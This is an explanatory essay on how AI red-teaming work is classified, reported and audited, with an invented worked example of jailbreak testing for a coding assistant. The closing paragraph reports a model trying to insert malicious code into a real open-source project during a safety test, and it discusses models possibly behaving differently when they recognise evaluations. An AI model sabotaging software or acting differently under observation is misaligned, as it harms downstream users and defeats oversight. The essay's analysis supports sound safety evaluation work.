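Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons why OpenAI hires outside testers. Discovering new risks roughly matches capability discovery, and stress-testing protections is safeguard testing. The other two, gaining specialist knowledge (for example, of medicine or regional politics) and getting an independent opinion that reduces conflicts of interest, are good reasons to hire an outsider for any kind of test. An outside doctor could therefore serve all four goals in the same session.

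Ahmad and colleagues treat automation as a method, distinguishing manual, automated and mixed testing, so it isn't among the four goals. In OpenAI's process, testers also commonly record severity as a risk level for each finding, on a numbered scale or as low, medium or high, with notes on how they chose it. Nothing in the four goals indicates that these ratings exist.

HiddenLayer's *Three Distinct Categories Of AI Red Teaming* (2024), a company blog post, sorts the tests by target. Testers can attack an AI system that a business already uses, measure dangerous abilities in the most advanced models, or try to steal those models' weights by breaking into the developer's network or offices. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to making clear what a test examined, because it separates a model's abilities from the protections around a product. HiddenLayer also connects the last two categories,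 since a developer who knows what a model can do can better judge how heavily to guard its weights. It calls attacks on deployed systems the most widely applicable kind, which is probably true, though HiddenLayer also sells those tests.

The four activities of capability discovery, safeguard testing, automated attacks and severity rating do not include weight theft, uplift studies or alignment tests. Any fixed list of kinds of test will probably need additions every year or two.

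Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teaming is too narrow, so they widen the term as well as dividing it. Their system-level work covers seven stages of a project, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, and at retirement it asks what will happen to the stored data. In model-level work, testers look for the limits of a model's abilities and for unexpected behaviour. A third "meta-level" covers risks that arise when technology, organisations and their surroundings interact. The split would help a company that tested its chatbot but forgot the database behind it. However, readers still couldn't tell from the label "model-level" whether the safeguards were on, because it covers tests with and without them.

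Anthropic's 2024 post *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* lists methods, including testing by policy and national security specialists, testing in several languages, attacks by other language models, tests with images, and open-ended testing by crowds or communities. NIST's Generative AI Profile, also from 2024, sorts red teaming mainly by who does it: the general public, experts, a combination of the two, or people working together with AI systems. Both lists are useful for planning a project, but "expert red teaming" could mean that a virologist measured what a model knows or tried to get past its filters.

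| List | Sorts by | Capability discovery | Safeguard test | Automated attack | Severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Purpose | Mostly covered by "discovery of novel risks" | Covered | A method, not a goal | A field that testers fill in |
| HiddenLayer | Target | Covered | Covered, for deployed systems | No category | No category |
| Majumdar and colleagues | System or model | Part of model-level work | Split between both levels | No category | Part of follow-up work |
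| Anthropic's post | Method | Mixed in with expert testing | Mixed in with expert testing | Covered | No category |
| NIST's profile | Tester | Not separated | Not separated | Partly covered by people working with AI | No category |

The empty column matters because a finding changes a decision only after somebody has judged how bad it is. Companies are often vague about how they make that judgment too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ran from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores are for written policies, so a company's practice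 may be better or worse. Still, if a company hasn't decided in advance what counts as severe, readers can't tell from better test names whether a finding should have stopped a release.

New names also do nothing about Dora's complaint that much of the work is shallow.

### Reporting the same facts every time

Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions for a team to answer before, during and after a test.

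Before the test, the team records which version of the model it will examine, which safeguards are in place and what threat model it will use. It also records why it chose this weakness over others, how much risk is acceptable, what counts as success, and who is on the team and what they might overlook. During the test, it records the time limit, computing power, instructions, tools and access, and whether these realistically match an attacker's. Afterwards, it records the cost of the work, who may read the report, why it withheld anything, and who will fix the problems and check the fixes.

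Answering some of these questions in advance prevents a team from calling whatever it finds a success. Finding twelve jailbreaks is a good result if the goal was to collect examples for the engineers, but a bad one if it was to show that the product was ready for release.

Feffer and colleagues describe their question bank as a starting point, and its use is optional. They suggest that published reports cover at least the resources used, whether the test met its goals, the resulting fixes, and any other evaluations of the same system. That minimum is too short, because a company could satisfy all four items without saying which version it tested or whether the safeguards were on. Both questions are in the full bank.

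*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into a checklist for one kind of test, benchmarks that use fixed sets of questions to measure chemical and biological abilities. The researchers, several of whom work at METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report that follows the checklist gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. It also states whether anyone checked an automated grader against human graders, and what result would have ruled the dangerous ability in or out.

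The item about active safeguards matters because some developers publish only the results for models that already have safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after somebody found a jailbreak. The developer also states how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about what the results meant. These two items are unusual and would be very informative, for example if the staff had only one day.

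STREAM is voluntary, comes with a three-page template, and doesn't set rules for human red teaming. The STREAM paper says the standard could easily be extended from biology and chemistry to subjects such as hacking. It also stresses that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could fully document a useless benchmark. This is a serious limit, because even specialists find it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what they intend, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A full report at least gives other specialists a chance to notice the flaw.

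### One sentence rewritten as four

Suppose a company called Larkfield releases a coding assistant, Heron, and announces that "the model was extensively red-teamed". Both the company and the figures are invented. With a separate statement for each activity, the announcement might read like this:

1. **Capability discovery.** Three security specialists spent 15 days testing a copy of Heron without filters or trained refusals. They gave it 40 tasks that involved breaking into simulated small-company networks, with ten runs per task. It completed 11 of the tasks at least once. This doesn't show what Heron could do with better tools or a skilled human partner, or whether a customer could get the same help.
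2. **Safeguard test.** Four outside testers with ordinary accounts spent 60 hours trying to get help with those 11 tasks from the finished product, with every protection working. They succeeded with one task, after 22 hours. Larkfield blocked that jailbreak, which then failed in 60 more attempts. This doesn't show that other jailbreaks would fail, or that Heron would refuse if somebody stole its weights.
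3. **Automated attack.** A program sent the product 5,000 hacking requests, once each, and an automated judge counted 200 replies (4%) as harmful. After correction for the judge's errors, the estimate is about 2.3%. This doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed, or whether the harmful replies would have worked.
4. **Severity rating.** Three people, two of them from outside Larkfield, separately rated the successful jailbreak on a scale that the company had published before testing. Two chose "high". The third chose "medium", because a free tool already does much of the same work. The ratings don't show how many people would attempt the attack, and they cover no harm except hacking.

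For the third statement, people labelled a sample of Heron's replies by hand. They found that the judge catches 90% of real successes (a true positive rate of 0.90) and wrongly flags 2% of failures (a false positive rate of 0.02). The correction for judge errors then gives

(0.04 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.023

About 114 of the 5,000 requests really succeeded. The judge flagged about 102 of these, along with about 98 that had failed, so nearly half of its 200 flags were wrong.

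The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. Suppose the false positive rate came from 500 failed attacks, ten of which the judge had flagged. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.7%, and the corrected success rate from under 0.5% to more than 3%. A careful report would give that range, or Larkfield could narrow it by paying people to label more replies.

The four statements are too long for a headline, and most readers will see only a summary. Larkfield could shorten them without going back to "extensively red-teamed": "With its safeguards off, Heron completed 11 of 40 hacking tasks. With them on, outside testers got it to help with one of those 11 tasks in 60 hours." A journalist could copy those two sentences without misleading readers about which test was which.

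### Grading how far an audit can be trusted

Larkfield's statements are still its own account of its product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to check such claims and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They come from more than two dozen organisations, including AVERI, GovAI and METR, but they caution that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

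| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with a way to switch filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access, samples of training and testing records, and staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
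| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Completely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels weren't feasible when they wrote. The cost estimates are loose, but even the estimate for the cheapest level is above the $200,000 that Forrester tells buyers to expect for a full AI red-teaming assessment.

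Each level sets a minimum of time and access for its label, much as security rules specify what a penetration test must include. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that auditors with three weeks and ordinary query access found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is much better than "extensively red-teamed" because it specifies the auditors' time and access and limits the claim to what they looked for. It still omits whether the filters were on. The methods for AAL-1 and AAL-2 also include "limited" and "extensive" red teaming, so the new labels keep some of the old ambiguity.

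*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would grade the danger from AI, whereas assurance levels describe the audit. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. Independent examiners would check those safeguards from inside the companies.

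This plan centres on severity rating, the activity missing from the five lists. Companies would also no longer choose the thresholds, which their own policies often leave vague. The hardest part would be deciding which test results put a model in which level, because the worst AI harms haven't happened yet, whereas pathogens have a long record of infections to draw on.

If both schemes came into use, a high number would be reassuring on one scale and alarming on the other, so anyone describing a model as "level 4" would need to say which scale they were using.

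### Plans for a body to certify models

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for advanced AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The federal government may be receptive. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar.

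Hassabis wrote that rapid progress requires a new approach to testing the *capabilities* of advanced models. If the body tested only capabilities, its approval would not show whether a model's safeguards work. But nobody outside the company would know what a stolen copy could do if the body tested only finished products. Its founders could specify in a paragraph what it will test.

Two weaker arrangements already exist. In October, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path towards self-regulation. Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. The second arrangement, California's SB 53, relies on companies to disclose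 how they manage risk and on public bodies to check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, the state would have little means of checking the companies' claims.

### When one project mixes several activities

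The most practical objection to splitting the term is that real projects combine several kinds of work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects. More than half had under a year of experience. One safety researcher described days spent reading about new threats, simulating attacks, analysing the results and recommending repairs to other departments. Another interviewee's team attacked its own app and then worked out where and how to fix it.

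A team can label each finding, rather than the whole project, with the version tested, the safeguards that were on and the question the team was trying to answer. OpenAI's 41 experts could have done this with GPT-4 even though their exercise covered both abilities and safeguards. The extra work is small, because OpenAI's testers already record a category and a risk level for each finding. These labels would also let a team report a jailbreak and a dangerous ability from the same conversation as separate results.

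### When defenders know the categories

Publishing a list of harms or attacks lets defenders prepare for them. Ren and colleagues found that when defence teams know the listed risks in advance, they often strengthen the system against exactly those. Managers then push the red team to find something new. One outside expert remembered being told to use his imagination, because the engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online.

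That manager's assumption is risky. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that had been public since the previous model, so somebody evidently needs to keep trying old attacks. Preparation can also be shallow. The same expert tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would reproduce any of four to five thousand sensitive keywords on a list. A chatbot could pass that test by avoiding the words while still expressing the ideas.

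The study is small, and the story about documented strategies comes from one person, so it can't show how common the problem is. It is a good argument against publishing a test's individual attacks, but a weak one against naming the activities. A developer who knows a safeguard test is coming, but not which attacks it will include, has to improve the safeguards in general. Brundage and colleagues accordingly have auditors use private question sets, even at the lowest level.

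### What a fuller report gives away

Keeping a test's questions private makes it harder to cheat on but also harder for outsiders to check. Publishing results raises the same conflict, since a detailed report of a successful jailbreak can serve as instructions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement about them in the report.

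Most of the information readers need isn't sensitive. Larkfield could publish the 22 hours, the 11 tasks and the state of the filters while keeping the jailbreak secret. Attackers would learn that Heron can be jailbroken with about a day's work, which most of them would already have assumed.

The third party needs access, though, and companies can refuse it. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no way to require access. Anthropic has not explained why.

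Embarrassment may be a bigger obstacle to reporting than the risk of helping attackers. One of the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win because it would avoid trouble later. Another had found a way into the back end of a weather prediction system, and said that furious leaders ordered the team to stop. A report with a mandatory space for results would not reveal either event. It would also need a question about whether anyone stopped, shortened or redirected the test, and why. Feffer and colleagues' question bank doesn't include one.

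### When a form looks like a certificate

Readers can mistake a completed reporting form for approval, especially if it comes with a grade. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that outsiders can score a developer's report against it. A report could earn full marks for clearly documenting that a model is dangerous, and a reader who saw only the score might think the model was safe. AAL-1 carries a similar risk because "passed an AAL-1 audit" would sound impressive in an advertisement, even though Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields wouldn't count work at that level as an audit.

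Minimum standards also make it easy for companies to do only slightly more than required. An engineer at a Chinese online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company would try to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. A company with that attitude would complete a reporting form but do as little testing as the form allowed. The form would still have some value, because reporting publicly that two testers spent one afternoon on a test would make the company look bad.

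An expiry rule would also help. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, for example after a major change to the system. Brinsa would tie each approval to a specific combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. An assistant approved to draft emails would then need a new review before it could send them, even if the model hadn't changed.

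Neither rule settles what a certificate should state when competent people interpret the same evidence differently. In July 2026, during an AI Security Institute test with the usual hacking safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. When Anthropic later replayed the situation, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, and Anthropic's newer models did so between 0 and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that the newer models behaved better only because they recognised a test, but the institute thought this was unclear, since those models mention being evaluated far more often. A certificate with a single verdict could give only one of these interpretations, whereas a report that included STREAM's item on disagreements could give both.
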